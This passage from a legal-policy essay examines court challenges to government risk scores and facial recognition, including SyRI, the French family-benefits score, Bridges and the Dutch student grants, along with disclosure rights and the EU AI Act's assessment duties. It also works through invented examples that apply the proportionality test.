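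Parliament meanwhile debated a broader law on data sharing, which campaigners nicknamed "Super SyRI". It passed in 2024, took effect in 2025, and covers four standing partnerships of public bodies, some of which can include private parties such as banks. The partnerships deal with organised crime, financial crime, unexplained wealth, and people with combined care and crime problems. Benefit fraud is not the law's main subject, so it resembles SyRI more in method than in purpose. It has more safeguards than SyRI had, including limits on automated decisions and a duty to account for the logic behind automated analysis, but the Dutch data protection authority had advised the upper house to reject it. No court has yet had the chance to compare those safeguards with the 2020 ruling in a case as broad as SyRI's.

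### Finding out, and being allowed to sue

French law addresses notice more directly than the Dutch legislation did. *Transparence des algorithmes publics*, by the member of parliament Paula Forteza, describes a duty created in 2016 to tell people, through an "explicit mention", when an algorithm has contributed to an individual decision about them. Since July 2020, a fully automated decision without that notice has been void. Forteza was asking how the duty applied at the Caisse nationale des allocations familiales (Cnaf), the public fund that pays family, housing and some minimum-income benefits.

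A risk score can fall outside such a duty because it is used to choose whom to check, and an official later decides whether to stop or recover a benefit. Cnaf (2026) explains that its local offices pick some files because the records are inconsistent and others because an algorithm rates them as risky. A claimant who loses money after a check receives a decision about her income or household, and may never learn why the office checked her file.

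People sometimes learn about these systems from press reports. According to 24matins' *France Travail et l'IA des contrôles, pourquoi le sujet crispe* (2026), an internal document revealed in July 2026 that France's employment agency was testing a program that uses 26 criteria to choose which jobseekers to check. The program could eventually profile more than six million people a month. Without the leak, a jobseeker would have had little reason to ask about it.

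A challenger's suspicion may also turn out to be wrong, or at least impossible to prove. In 2023 human rights groups tried to stop several French municipalities from using BriefCam, a video analysis program that can recognise faces. According to the Council of Europe, the first court ordered the deletion of personal data, but the Conseil d'État found that nobody had activated facial recognition and overturned the order. Only the municipalities knew which functions they had switched on, though the groups could know what the software was able to do.

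Rules on standing decide whether people who are unsure that a system was used on them can still challenge it. In *Roman Zakharov v. Russia* (2015), the European Court of Human Rights let a magazine editor challenge Russia's phone interception system without having to prove that anyone had listened to his calls, because the law could affect every phone user and Russia offered no effective way to find out. The US Supreme Court had taken the opposite approach in *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), when it refused to hear lawyers and journalists who could not show that the government had intercepted their communications or certainly would. The European approach suits secret scoring systems better, because under the American one a state can avoid challenges by keeping people from finding out that they were scored.

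### The French challenge to the family-benefits score

The largest case of this kind in France concerns Cnaf's score. In October 2024 fifteen organisations asked the Conseil d'État to rule on it. They had no individual decision to contest, so they first asked the fund to abolish the system, then challenged its failure to do so (La Quadrature du Net, *Application instituting proceedings*, 2024). The coalition had grown to 25 organisations by early 2026. According to the coalition, the fund analyses the data of 32 million people and calculates 13 million scores every month (Syndicat des avocats de France, *Algorithme discriminatoire de notation de la CNAF*, 2026). Factors that raise a score include low income, unemployment and living on minimum benefits.

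The claimants argue that the system is disproportionate, that it discriminates directly and indirectly, and that it breaks the rule in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) against decisions based solely on automated processing. They have had difficulty getting hold of the model because the fund refused to publish the code in use. According to La Quadrature du Net, the fund released the code of a new version on 15 January 2026, and five days later filed a brief that still defended keeping the current code secret.

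The new version did not settle the dispute, because the fund was using a 2018 model when it refused to abolish the score. The campaigners asked for that model on 28 January and had received no answer when they filed their next observations in February (La Quadrature du Net (2026)). They did have a 2025 internal study of both versions, which they read as recognising discriminatory effects (La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF’s discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026)). The case was still pending then, and the claimants wanted the Conseil d'État to refer it to the EU's Court of Justice.

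Public bodies can change a system while a case about it is under way, as London's police did with their facial recognition policy. The change may be an improvement, but it makes the challenger start again on the evidence. Judges should be slow to treat an old model as irrelevant when people lost money because of it.

In notes published by Cnaf (2025), members of the fund's ethics working group recalled that the Council of Europe had urged states since 2017 to give up targeting models of this sort and choose files at random, or at least to justify the targeting very rigorously. The members expected the argument about random checks to be hard to avoid.

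### What the state has to explain

Once a challenger knows about a system, several bodies of law can require the state or a company to explain it. These laws differ in who may ask for an explanation and how much of one they receive.

The *duty to give reasons* is part of ordinary administrative law. In 2024, Greece's highest administrative court, the Council of State, ruled on the case of a civil engineer who had applied for a subsidy for young professionals. An algorithm had rejected him after assessing factors such as income, profession, age and years of activity. The court held that an automated refusal must set out the main stages of the calculation and the facts used in it. A sufficient letter might tell him, with hypothetical figures, that he scored 20 of 40 points for income and 15 of 30 for years in practice, and that the cut-off was 60 in total. He could then check each figure against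 his tax return. If the letter said only "not eligible", he would have nothing specific to dispute and a judge could not review the reasoning.

Such reasons are easy to write when the program applies a fixed scoring rule. A model trained on thousands of past cases may have no stages that a layperson could follow. This also supports comparing the model with a simple rule at the necessity step, because people can still defend themselves under a simple rule.

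Courts elsewhere have applied similar duties. In 2017, the highest Dutch administrative court ruled that an authority that relies on software to grant environmental permits must disclose the data, the assumptions and how the software works. Otherwise, only the authority could argue about the result in court. In 2019, Italy's Council of State held that a program for assigning teachers to schools breached the principles of impartiality and transparency because no one could understand its criteria.

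The *right of access* under the GDPR lets a person ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in a fully automated decision. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025), a mobile phone company refused a woman in Austria a contract costing about ten euros a month because an automated credit check rated her a poor risk. She won an order requiring the credit agency to explain the rating, then had to go back to court to get the order enforced.

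The EU's Court of Justice held that the woman in Austria was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complicated formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because most people couldn't use either. It might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result, for example, that she would have passed with one fewer unpaid bill.

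The credit agency had relied on trade secrets, but the judges held that national law can't automatically deny access on that ground. The company must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides what the person may see. This seems the most useful part of the ruling for public systems because it addresses the problem in the SyRI case, where the judges had to rule on a model they had never seen.

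This right is limited in both scope and content. It covers only decisions made solely by automated means, and a welfare office will say that an official decides. In its 2023 *SCHUFA* ruling, the Court of Justice held that a credit score counts as such a decision if the lender relies heavily on it. The French claimants have raised the question, among others, of whether a score that triggers a fraud check also counts. The judges in The Hague thought that a risk report significantly affected a person's private life, but did not decide whether it met the GDPR's definition of an automated decision.

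An explanation of one result also can't show an error in the program that affects everyone. *Access to documents* may be more useful for finding such errors. Spain's government uses a program called BOSCO to decide who qualifies for a discount on electricity bills. Civio, a foundation that campaigns for open government, suspected that BOSCO was refusing people entitled to the discount and asked for the source code in 2018. Spain's transparency council granted it technical documents but not the code, and two courts upheld that decision, citing intellectual property and security.

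In September 2025 the Spanish Supreme Court overruled them and ordered the government to give Civio access to the code. The court reasoned that citizens need to be able to check programs that determine their rights, and that the state's copyright in software it uses for public duties weighs little against this. It did not accept that disclosure would necessarily make the program less secure, because outside scrutiny can also reveal weaknesses. The ruling sets out a strong principle, but Civio waited seven years for it, and in the meantime people who were wrongly refused the discount went on paying full price.

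Code reveals most about a program like BOSCO, which applies written rules, because a lawyer can compare the code with the decree and find any line that misapplies it. With a statistical score, anyone can use the published code and weights to calculate the score of an invented family, so campaigners can show that losing a job raises the score. They can't calculate how often the score is wrong about real families without the results of the checks.

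### When may the state refuse?

In *Restricting access to AI decision-making in the public interest*, Warthon (2024) applies the proportionality test to a government's refusal to disclose information about an AI system. Governments usually refuse on the grounds that people will game the system or that answering requests takes too much of officials' time. Warthon accepts that preventing gaming and saving time may be legitimate aims, but argues that an authority must prove that disclosure would harm them and show that it has dealt with possible flaws in the system. Secrecy also hides bad design, so an official can cite gaming to avoid embarrassment.

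Suppose the welfare office in the earlier example scores claimants using their age, number of children, past addresses and reported working hours. Secrecy about age and children doesn't serve the aim, because nobody can change those to fool the software. Secrecy about working hours might, since a dishonest claimant could report a figure just below the level that attracts attention. At the necessity step, the office could name all four factors and withhold only the exact thresholds. It could also let an independent expert inspect everything under a confidentiality agreement. Warthon mentions trusted intermediaries and non-disclosure agreements as milder means than a complete refusal to disclose.

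At the balancing step, Warthon looks at how sensitive the data are, how serious the restriction is and whether the person has another way to get redress. Someone whose benefit has been stopped should therefore learn more than someone the software only scored. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, has advised that a burden on public budgets does not by itself justify restricting people's rights.

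Warthon acknowledges a practical weakness in the approach. The public body that uses the system has the duty to answer, but the supplier often holds the information. Few public buyers have the bargaining power to solve this by contract, so Warthon thinks direct legal duties on suppliers may work better. The EU's AI Act requires suppliers of certain systems to inform the organisations that use them, but this requirement is mainly meant to help those organisations operate the software, and a person refused a benefit gains only indirectly.

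The Court of Justice went further in its ruling on airline passenger data, at least for cases that reach a judge. Before that stage, the authorities need not show passengers the exact criteria, but must ensure that passengers understand enough to decide whether to sue. In court, the judge must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence, including the criteria and how the program applied them. The passenger must be able to examine them too, unless state security is at risk. The same staged disclosure would suit fraud scores, because few people sue and those who do pose little risk of gaming the scores.

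### When the police don't have the evidence either

In *Bridges*, the missing information was whether the Cardiff cameras made more mistakes with women or with people from ethnic minorities. The claim relied on the public sector equality duty, which requires British authorities to consider how their actions affect equality. Because this is a duty to inquire, Bridges did not have to prove that the software was biased, and the Court of Appeal did not find that it was.

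South Wales Police had never tried to find out whether its facial recognition software was biased by sex or ethnicity. The supplier said it had trained the software on roughly equal numbers of men and women and on faces from many ethnic groups, but it kept the details secret for commercial reasons. An expert witness said that without the training data, nobody outside the company could check this. The judges said they understood the company's wish for secrecy, but that it did not enable the police to meet a duty that was theirs alone.

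The police also argued that officers checked each alert before anyone acted on it. The judges were not persuaded, because people also make mistakes in recognising faces. An officer had compared the alerts by sex and race, but could not calculate a false-alert rate for each group because the software had deleted the faces of everyone else who walked past. The judges considered this automatic deletion a crucial protection for privacy, but it made it impossible to measure bias from street deployments alone. The solution is to test the software with volunteers, as the National Physical Laboratory later did.

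This part of the ruling may have done more than the proportionality test could have. The same judges thought the effect on Bridges was negligible, so the balancing step would have given the police no reason to investigate. The equality duty gave them a reason, whether or not the cameras had ever misidentified him. But the court only declared that the police had acted unlawfully, which helps only if the force responds.

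### Throwing out the evidence

A Dutch student won a more tangible result in 2024. Students in the Netherlands receive a larger grant if they live away from their parents. The agency that pays the grants, Dienst Uitvoering Onderwijs (DUO), sent inspectors to check some of their addresses. From 2012, it chose whom to visit partly by using a risk profile, which gave higher scores to younger students, students in vocational education and students who lived close to their parents.

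None of these factors is based on origin, but students with a migration background are more likely to attend vocational courses and to live near their parents, so the profile selected them more often. In 2023 reporters asked lawyers about the accused students they represented and found that nearly all of them had a migration background. DUO then suspended the profile, and the government later apologised for indirect discrimination, where a rule disadvantages a protected group without naming it and without adequate justification.

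According to the Council of Europe, the District Court of Overijssel held that the profile had selected students from particular backgrounds without sufficient justification, and that DUO therefore could not use the evidence it had gathered. DUO's case against the student depended on the inspectors' visit, so without that evidence it had no ground for taking the money back.

The obvious objection is that the inspectors may have been right, since the way students are selected affects who gets caught but not whether a finding is true. A student who did live at home keeps money he was not entitled to, while a student who did the same thing but was picked at random has to repay.

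The court's approach still seems justified. If agencies could always use what they found, they would face no consequences for using a discriminatory profile, and each student would lose because the evidence against him was accurate. Compensation for the discrimination alone would be an alternative, but few people would sue for a small sum over a half-hour intrusion. Excluding the evidence also gives a student a practical reason to ask how the agency chose him. In November 2024 the government responded by setting aside 61 million euros to repay more than 10,000 students, whether or not they had gone to court.

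### One person's claim or the whole scheme

An individual challenge and a review of the whole scheme reveal different facts. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that single parents made 10,000 of the 100,000 claims in the welfare office example, and that the earlier totals divide as follows.

| | Claims | Wrong claims | Wrong claims flagged | Correct claims flagged | Share of correct claims flagged | Precision |
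|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single parents | 10,000 | 500 | 300 | 2,700 | 28% | 10% |
| Everyone else | 90,000 | 1,500 | 900 | 7,100 | 8% | 11% |

A single parent who makes a correct claim is three and a half times as likely to be checked as anyone else who makes one. She can't discover this from her own case, because she knows only that the office asked for her bank statements and found nothing wrong. If she sues, the office can truthfully say that it had a reason to check her and that the check did her little harm.

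Only someone with the figures for the whole scheme can see the pattern, and those figures can support either side. The office will point out that flagged single parents are almost as likely as other flagged claimants to have made a wrong claim, while the campaigners will point to the 28 per cent. Both are correct, because single parents in the example make wrong claims three times as often as other claimants, perhaps because their benefits have more complicated rules. Under European equality law, the office would have to show that its score is a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim, so the four steps apply again, this time to a group.

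Reviewing the whole scheme may give a wronged person nothing. The SyRI judgment stopped the legislation but awarded no damages. The groups that brought the case could not have claimed any, because the Dutch rules that applied to their action allowed associations to seek declarations and orders but not money. Those rules changed for actions started from 2020. Bridges, too, won a declaration about a policy rather than damages.

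Individual claims can also fail in large numbers when each judge sees only one file. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded that they repay whole years of benefit over small errors. Many appealed, but until October 2019 the highest administrative court upheld the strict reading of the law behind the demands. The discrimination emerged outside these appeals, when the data protection authority, which could examine the software, found that the risk model had used nationality without objective justification, as the Council of Europe records. Compensation came from a political settlement after a parliamentary inquiry.

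The student grants case shows how investigating a scheme and challenging an individual decision can work together. Journalists and government investigators uncovered the pattern, one student used it to defeat the case against him, and the government then repaid people who had never sued. For this to happen regularly, a finding against a scheme should oblige the agency to trace and reopen the individual decisions that depended on the scheme.

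An agency can't tell whom to repay if it deletes its scores or doesn't note which version of the model it used. But deletion protects privacy, and the Court of Justice weighed the conflict between keeping records and protecting privacy in *Rijkeboer* (C-553/07, 2009), a case Warthon discusses. A resident of Rotterdam had asked who received his data over two years, and the city had erased the records for the first year. The judges held that the time limit for keeping such records had to balance the burden of storage against the person's interest in using his rights. By the same reasoning, an agency should keep a risk score, the model version and the reason for the check at least until the deadline for challenging the decision has passed.

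## Can officials apply the test before a system is switched on?

A court that rules after deployment can stop a system or order repayment, but it can't undo the scans and wrongful refusals that have already happened. The Dutch government had a legal basis for SyRI for six years before judges in The Hague ruled on it. Some laws and official guides therefore call for officials to work through similar questions before deploying a system. Officials are well placed to do this because they have information that challengers lack and can still change the design easily. But they are also judging a plan that they or their colleagues want to carry out.

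### Real-time facial recognition under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 bans police from using real-time facial recognition in public places, then allows exceptions. The relevant provision is Article 5, which RGPD's *Prohibited AI practices* reproduces. Police may use the technology only if it is strictly necessary for one of these aims:

- to look for particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people
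- to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life or safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack
- to find or identify someone suspected of an offence on a fixed list that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years

The list of offences includes murder, rape, drug trafficking, and organised or armed robbery. Each member state must pass its own law before its police can use any of the exceptions, and that law may be stricter than the Act.

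The legislators have thus largely settled the legitimate aim step in advance. A police force that wanted to find a lone protester on the metro, as in *Glukhin*, would fail the test at this step, before any weighing. In the illustrative city, suppose that six of the twenty robbery suspects used weapons and that four of the other eighty people on the watchlist are wanted for rape or murder. The police could then search for only ten of the 100 people.

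Article 5 also requires the police and the approving authority to consider the seriousness, probability and scale of both the harm if the police don't use the system and the consequences for everyone's rights if they do. Because scale counts on both sides, an authority could not follow the Court of Appeal in *Bridges* and exclude the number of people scanned from the comparison.

Police must complete a fundamental rights impact assessment and register the system in an EU database. They then need approval for each use from a court or an independent administrative authority whose decision is binding. *Recital 35* of the EU's AI Act describes this approval as "express and specific", so a general licence to use cameras would not be enough. The court or authority may approve a use only if it is satisfied, from "objective evidence or clear indications", that the use is necessary and proportionate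 and that the police have limited the time, the area and the people sought to what is strictly necessary.

In an emergency the police may begin without approval, but they must apply within 24 hours. If the authority refuses, they must stop immediately and delete the data and results. The police must also report each use to two regulators, which send the Commission yearly figures on the number of requests for approval and their outcomes.

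The authorisation rule in Article 5 is the closest that any major law comes to turning the four steps into an approval procedure. Its weak point is suitability. The authority must be satisfied that the use is necessary, but Article 5 doesn't mention the hit rate, the false-alert rate or the likelihood that the wanted person will pass the cameras. Nor does it require anyone to argue on behalf of the passers-by. A judge could ask for those figures, and probably should, but would still be following the rule without them.

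The procedure also covers only live searches. The Act counts a search made after a short delay as live, so police can't avoid the rule by waiting a few minutes. Searches of older footage have a lighter rule that sometimes lets police request approval up to 48 hours afterwards.

### The assessment for other high-risk systems

Most public-sector AI systems need no outside approval. The EU AI Act classes certain uses as high-risk, including many in policing, migration, education, employment and public benefits. Under Article 27, public bodies and private providers of public services must assess how such a system would affect fundamental rights before they first use it. Companies that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance have the same duty. Systems that help run critical infrastructure are exempt.

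The table sets the contents of this assessment, and the rule for police cameras, against the steps of the test.

| Step | Article 5: real-time facial recognition by police | Article 27: other high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|
| Legality | A national law with detailed rules | Nothing |
| Legitimate aim | A closed list | A description of the process in which the agency will use the system |
| Suitability | Evidence of necessity, with no particular figures | Nothing |
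| Necessity | Strict limits on time, place and people | How long and how often the agency will use the system, but no alternatives |
| Balancing | Seriousness, probability and scale of harm on both sides | Who may suffer harm and how, human oversight, and plans for when harm occurs, but no benefits |
| Who decides | A court or independent authority | The agency, which notifies a regulator of the result |

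An agency could complete every part of an Article 27 assessment for a fraud score that finds no more wrong claims than random selection would. The agency would describe the score, the claimants and the risks, name the officials who oversee it, and explain how to complain. Article 27 does not specify which findings should stop the project or require the agency to wait for the regulator's reply before using the score.

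Data protection law fills part of this gap. Under the GDPR, an agency must assess in an impact assessment whether high-risk data processing is necessary and proportionate, and if it can't reduce a high risk, it must consult the data protection authority before the processing starts. Police forces, whose data processing is often more intrusive, come under a separate directive that does not list necessity or proportionality among the required contents of an impact assessment.

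The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 law that amended the AI Act, changed how the rights assessment relates to the data protection assessment. Under the original wording, reproduced in AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27*, the rights assessment "shall complement" the data protection one. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text from the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows that an agency may now refer to the data protection assessment or copy parts of it, so officials need not write the same thing twice. This could also bring the proportionality question into the rights assessment, although data protection officers usually ask whether the agency needs each item of data, a narrower question than whether it may refuse benefits on this basis.

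The Omnibus also delayed the duty, which was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The rules for listed uses such as biometrics, education and access to essential services will now apply from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. Older systems also get a grace period, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. As passed in 2024, the Act covered systems already in use only if their design later changed significantly, though it gave public authorities until August 2030 to make theirs comply. An agency that switches a system on in November 2027 may therefore avoid the assessment for some time. Police who want to use live facial recognition can't delay the assessment, because Article 5, which has applied since February 2025, makes it a condition of approval.

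Article 27 lets an agency rely on an earlier assessment of a similar case, or on one by the system's supplier. Reusing an assessment makes sense for describing the software, but not for judging its effects. A fraud score that works in one welfare office can be nearly useless in another where fewer claims are fraudulent, and a supplier can't predict that without the second office's figures.

The risks an agency looks for also depend on which rights it considers. The Act names 23, but Lasek-Markey and Hogan (2025) argue in *Delivering on the Promise of the Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments* that AI can affect others. They also examine how well the model serves people who face several disadvantages at once. An official who checks a system's effects on women and then on migrants may miss a problem that affects only migrant women.

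### Two British lists of questions

The most detailed practical guides come from British work on surveillance. *Privacy Intrusion and National Security in the Age of AI* (Janjeva, Calder and Oswald, 2023) contains a framework for officials who want to run automated analysis on data they have already collected. The framework came out of a research centre at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. Its questions fall under six factors.

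| Factor | What officials should ask |
|---|---|
| Datasets | How sensitive are they? Could someone infer details about individuals? Would less data, or artificial data, be enough? Do the training data resemble the data the software will analyse? |
| Results | How accurate and explainable are they? Will they lead officials to collect more data? Who sees them? What happens after an error? |
| Human inspection | At what point does a person look? Can that person understand what the software has produced so far? Are there enough staff for the volume? |
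| Tool design | What assumptions did the designers make? Can users change the thresholds? When will the model need retraining? |
| Data management | Who has access, and how long does the agency keep each dataset? |
| Timelines and resources | How urgent and serious is the threat? Can the software deliver results in time? |

One question under "results" is whether intrusion stays constant, adds up or multiplies as a system covers more people. This bears directly on the dispute in *Bridges*. Few if any of the study's interviewees raised the issue, which suggests that practitioners rarely think about it unprompted.

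The research team interviewed 14 people between September 2022 and January 2023, mostly from government and law enforcement, with some outside lawyers. One question was whether officials should put numbers on intrusion. The lawyers were generally the most doubtful. Some interviewees feared that a formula would give "false confidence" in the middling cases where details matter most, though one thought figures might make it easier to explain a case to the judges who approve warrants. The group was too small and specialised to show what practitioners in general think.

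Janjeva and colleagues chose a set of questions without scores, so the answers don't produce a verdict of proportionate or disproportionate. They recommend closer internal scrutiny for riskier proposals. They also repeat a warning from the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, the British court that hears complaints about surveillance. An agency had described failures to comply with the law as "high legal risk", and the tribunal held that this label did not excuse breaking the law.

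In April 2025 the technical panel that advises Britain's surveillance oversight office built on this work with an aid that follows a model through four stages. Several of the aid's questions cover topics other than alternatives and suppliers.

- *Concept.* Does the model add a new ability, or do an old job on a much larger scale? What would a false positive and a false negative each cost, and does the answer change in an emergency? Which biases can't the designers avoid, and how will they tell people about them?
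- *Development.* Did the people who labelled the training data reveal anything sensitive that the purpose didn't require? If the agency adapts a supplier's model, could its data leak back to the supplier? Do the test results mean anything statistically?
- *Operation.* Is this a suitable use of this model? Can officials stop the analysis partway, so that it doesn't produce results nobody needs? Does the software produce results faster than people can check them?
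- *Exploitation.* Have the people who receive the results learned the model's limits? Does another model take the results in without anyone looking at them? How do staff report harm?

The aid ends with nine overall questions, including whether the data volumes are minimal, whether the tests are adequate, and whether the processes would stand up as evidence in court.

Courts almost never ask several of these questions. Judges usually see a finished system, so they don't ask about the people whose data was used to build it. They review one system at a time, while the aid includes questions about chains of models. Janjeva and colleagues go further, suggesting that an organisation count its automated systems each year and map how they feed into one another. Under the British guides, human inspection is also an intrusion in itself, because an official who reads a person's messages intrudes more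 than a program that sorts them. In the airline passenger case, the Court of Justice saw human review only as a safeguard. Both views are right, so an agency that adds reviewers to catch errors should recognise that more strangers will read people's files.

The aid's suggestion that more intrusion in training might mean less in use is hard to apply. Suppose the police in the illustrative city could halve their false alerts by adding photographs of 20,000 people to the training data. On each day with a million scans, false alerts would fall from ten to five, or by 1,000 over 200 such days. But the intrusion would fall on the 20,000 people, while others would benefit. If one of the 20,000 sued, a court would look at what the police had done to her, and would count the avoided stops as part of the aim. The police would also have to prove the improvement before they had the photographs, and Janjeva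 and colleagues concede that someone would still have to develop a way to measure it. Paying volunteers for their photographs would remove most of the problem.

The guides were written for people who already have legal powers and a lawful purpose, so they spend little time on legality and legitimate aim. The 2025 aid also states that its questions have "no correct or incorrect answers". The questions are good at revealing what officials have overlooked, but an official can answer them all candidly and still not know whether to go ahead.

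### One page for a system that drafts benefit decisions

An assessment is a test only if some finding would stop the project. In an invented example, a welfare office receives 40,000 applications for housing benefit a year, 30,000 of them from people entitled to it. Applicants wait nine weeks for a decision. The office wants to buy a language model that reads each file, proposes an award or a refusal, and drafts the letter for an official to check and sign.

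The AI Act's list of high-risk systems includes those that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for benefits, so this system is probably high-risk. The office might argue that drafting is only preparatory work, which the Act can exempt, but the exemption does not apply if the software profiles people. The assessment could fit on one page.

| Step | The office's answer | Evidence it needs | Finding that stops the project |
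|---|---|---|---|
| Legality | The law lets officials decide claims, and a published policy says that software may draft but an official must decide | Legal advice that names the power, and the text of the policy | No legal power to use the files this way, or rules that only staff can read |
| Legitimate aim | Cut the wait from nine weeks to five | Waiting times for the past two years | The only real gain is lower staff costs |
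| Suitability | Drafts save officials time | A timed trial against officials who work without drafts | Checking a draft takes as long as writing a letter |
| Necessity | Better than standard letters, more staff, or drafts of awards only | The same trial for each alternative | An alternative does nearly as well with clearly less harm |
| Balancing | Faster help outweighs the intrusion and the errors | Wrongful refusals with and without drafts, for each group of applicants | More wrongful refusals than today, overall or for any group |
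| Contestability | Each refusal gives the rule, the facts and the way to appeal, and the office keeps the draft and the model version | A test in which officials explain refusals without the draft in front of them | Officials can't explain refusals they have signed |

To get the figures, the office runs a trial on 4,000 past applications, 3,000 of them from entitled people. Senior staff decide each case independently, and the office treats their answer as correct. Ordinary officials working without the software's drafts wrongly refuse 60 of the entitled people. The software's drafts wrongly refuse 150. Officials who see the drafts correct 60 of these mistakes and sign the other 90. Over a year, that would mean 900 wrongful refusals with the software instead of 600 without it.

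The project therefore stops, at least in this form. The officials caught 40 per cent of the 150 mistakes. They would have had to catch 90, or 60 per cent, just to match the present error rate, even if they introduced no errors of their own. An assessment that recorded only that an official checks every draft would not have shown this shortfall.

The office then tries a milder version. The software drafts only awards, and any file it would have refused goes to an official who doesn't see its proposal. Officials wrongly refuse 40 people in this group, so the yearly total falls to 400. The wait drops to six weeks, compared with five under the original plan. Under the strict necessity test, the original plan would pass because it is a week faster, and fail only at balancing. On Lord Reed's wording it fails at necessity, since losing a week hardly compromises the aim. The milder version goes forward,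 provided that officials don't start signing wrong awards more readily.

If two senior officials each spent half an hour on every file, the trial would take 4,000 hours, or more than two years of one person's work. That seems reasonable for a system that will affect 40,000 people every year, but a small town council could not spare the staff and would have to share a trial with others. The office should also fill in the last column before it sees any results, because officials who have just bought a system will find it much easier to explain away 300 extra refusals than to set 300 as an acceptable number in advance.

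### What officials do in practice

The evidence on real assessments is thin but fairly consistent. *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by the EU's rights agency, FRA, covers systems used in asylum, education, employment, policing and public benefits. It draws on 38 interviews with suppliers, users and experts in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden (Agence Europe, *European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights calls for better assessment of impact*), as well as focus groups and interviews with people whose rights are at stake. FRA reported that many of those who work with high-risk systems did not know how to assess or reduce the risks to rights systematically.

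The interviews can't show how common this is across Europe, since 38 people in five countries are not a representative sample. Van der Have (2025) also notes in *Assessing high-risk artificial intelligence* that the interviews coincided with the adoption of the AI Act, when people were still unsure what it required. Some of them may have learned since. The delay to December 2027 gives them more time to do so, but also less reason to hurry.

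Dutch auditors looked at more systems in less depth. In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine algorithms that the government used and found that only three met all its basic requirements. In 2024 it asked 70 central government bodies about their AI and counted 433 systems. The bodies had not assessed the risks of more than half. The count relies on what each body reported and includes experiments, some of them harmless, so the unassessed systems were not necessarily dangerous. Still, these gaps remained four years after the SyRI judgment and after the childcare benefits scandal had brought down a government.

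An agency can also write an assessment that assumes its system is lawful. South Wales Police produced a data protection impact assessment for its facial recognition cameras, but in *Bridges* the Court of Appeal found it deficient because it assumed that the cameras did not violate the right to private life. The mistake was understandable, since the High Court had made it too, but it shows the limits of an assessment by people who believe their project is lawful. Muncaster (2026) reported in *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Roll* that in August 2026, six years after the ruling, Britain's privacy regulator was still urging police who use facial recognition to follow its recommendations on data governance.

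### Britain's planned law

The United Kingdom is not bound by the AI Act and has no statute specific to police facial recognition. The government consulted on one from December 2025 to 12 February 2026. The Home Office's *Options assessment consultation on a new legal framework* included among its topics how to weigh interference with privacy and other rights against the seriousness of the harm that the technology is meant to prevent. The government received 1,261 online responses and 588 emails but did not treat them as representative of public opinion, according to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026).

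The government published its plans on 4 November 2026. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) promises a statute that gives specific powers and duties to the police and other public bodies, and a single independent watchdog to take over and extend the work of existing overseers. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) adds independent testing of the technologies for bias by age, sex and race, and a statutory code of practice that the police will have to follow. In extreme cases, the watchdog could seek a court injunction to stop a force from using a technology.

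The law would also require deployments to be "intelligence led and proportionate", so that police use the cameras only when they believe that wanted people could be present. This is closer to what the Court of Appeal suggested in 2020 than London's hotspot policy is. But with 15,000 names on a watchlist, officers could believe that a wanted person might be on almost any busy street in London. Article 5 of the AI Act avoids this problem by allowing police to use the cameras "only to confirm the identity of the specifically targeted individual".

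The announcement does not mention independent approval of each deployment, which is the main safeguard in the EU rule. It also cites the fall in crime during the Croydon pilot, which is weak evidence that the cameras reduced crime. If the Home Office uses such figures to argue for a law, it will find it awkward to demand better evidence from police forces later.

William Webster, the current Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plans but found them short of detail. In his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he asks what the measures of necessity and proportionality will look like, who will decide whether a particular technology works and is acceptable, and whether the watchdog will have enough money. Those questions cover most of the four steps. The government intends to answer them in a Police Reform Bill, which it had not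 yet introduced when Webster wrote on 17 November. A week later the House of Commons Home Affairs Committee opened its own inquiry, whose questions include whether new police technologies deliver the benefits that forces expect (*New inquiry*, 2026).

### Who checks the officials' answers?

An official who has spent a year on a project and signed a contract for it has a strong incentive to find it proportionate. Even if she is honest, she may favour it because she knows the benefits in detail, while the people who may suffer from errors are mostly strangers to her. In London, the officers who authorise facial recognition deployments work for the same police force as the officers who request them.

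The most direct remedy is to give the decision to someone else, as Article 5 does. In *New Legal Framework for Law Enforcement Use of Biometrics* (2026), the British civil liberties group Liberty wanted the government to use the EU Act as its model. The weakness of outside approval is that the judge usually hears only one side. The American court that approves foreign intelligence surveillance refused about a dozen of some 34,000 applications between 1979 and 2012. Its defenders say, probably correctly, that it sent others back for changes and that government lawyers dropped the weak ones in advance. Still, such figures don't show whether the court is careful or compliant. The yearly reports under Article 5 will have the same problem unless they also include how many requests the authorities narrowed. Appointing a lawyer to argue for the passers-by would help more, and there is usually time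 to do this before a planned deployment.

Requiring a judge to approve every system would be excessive. An office that uses AI to sort its post should not have to go to court. In *Response to the UK Government's Consultation on New Legal Framework* (2026), the legal scholar Asress Gikay proposes tiers of authorisation, so that more intrusive uses need approval from a higher level. He also proposes an independent oversight body and a single place for complaints and redress. In June 2026 a group of digital rights organisations sent the Home Office a joint letter with their own list of minimum protections (Computer Weekly, *Civil society*, 2026).

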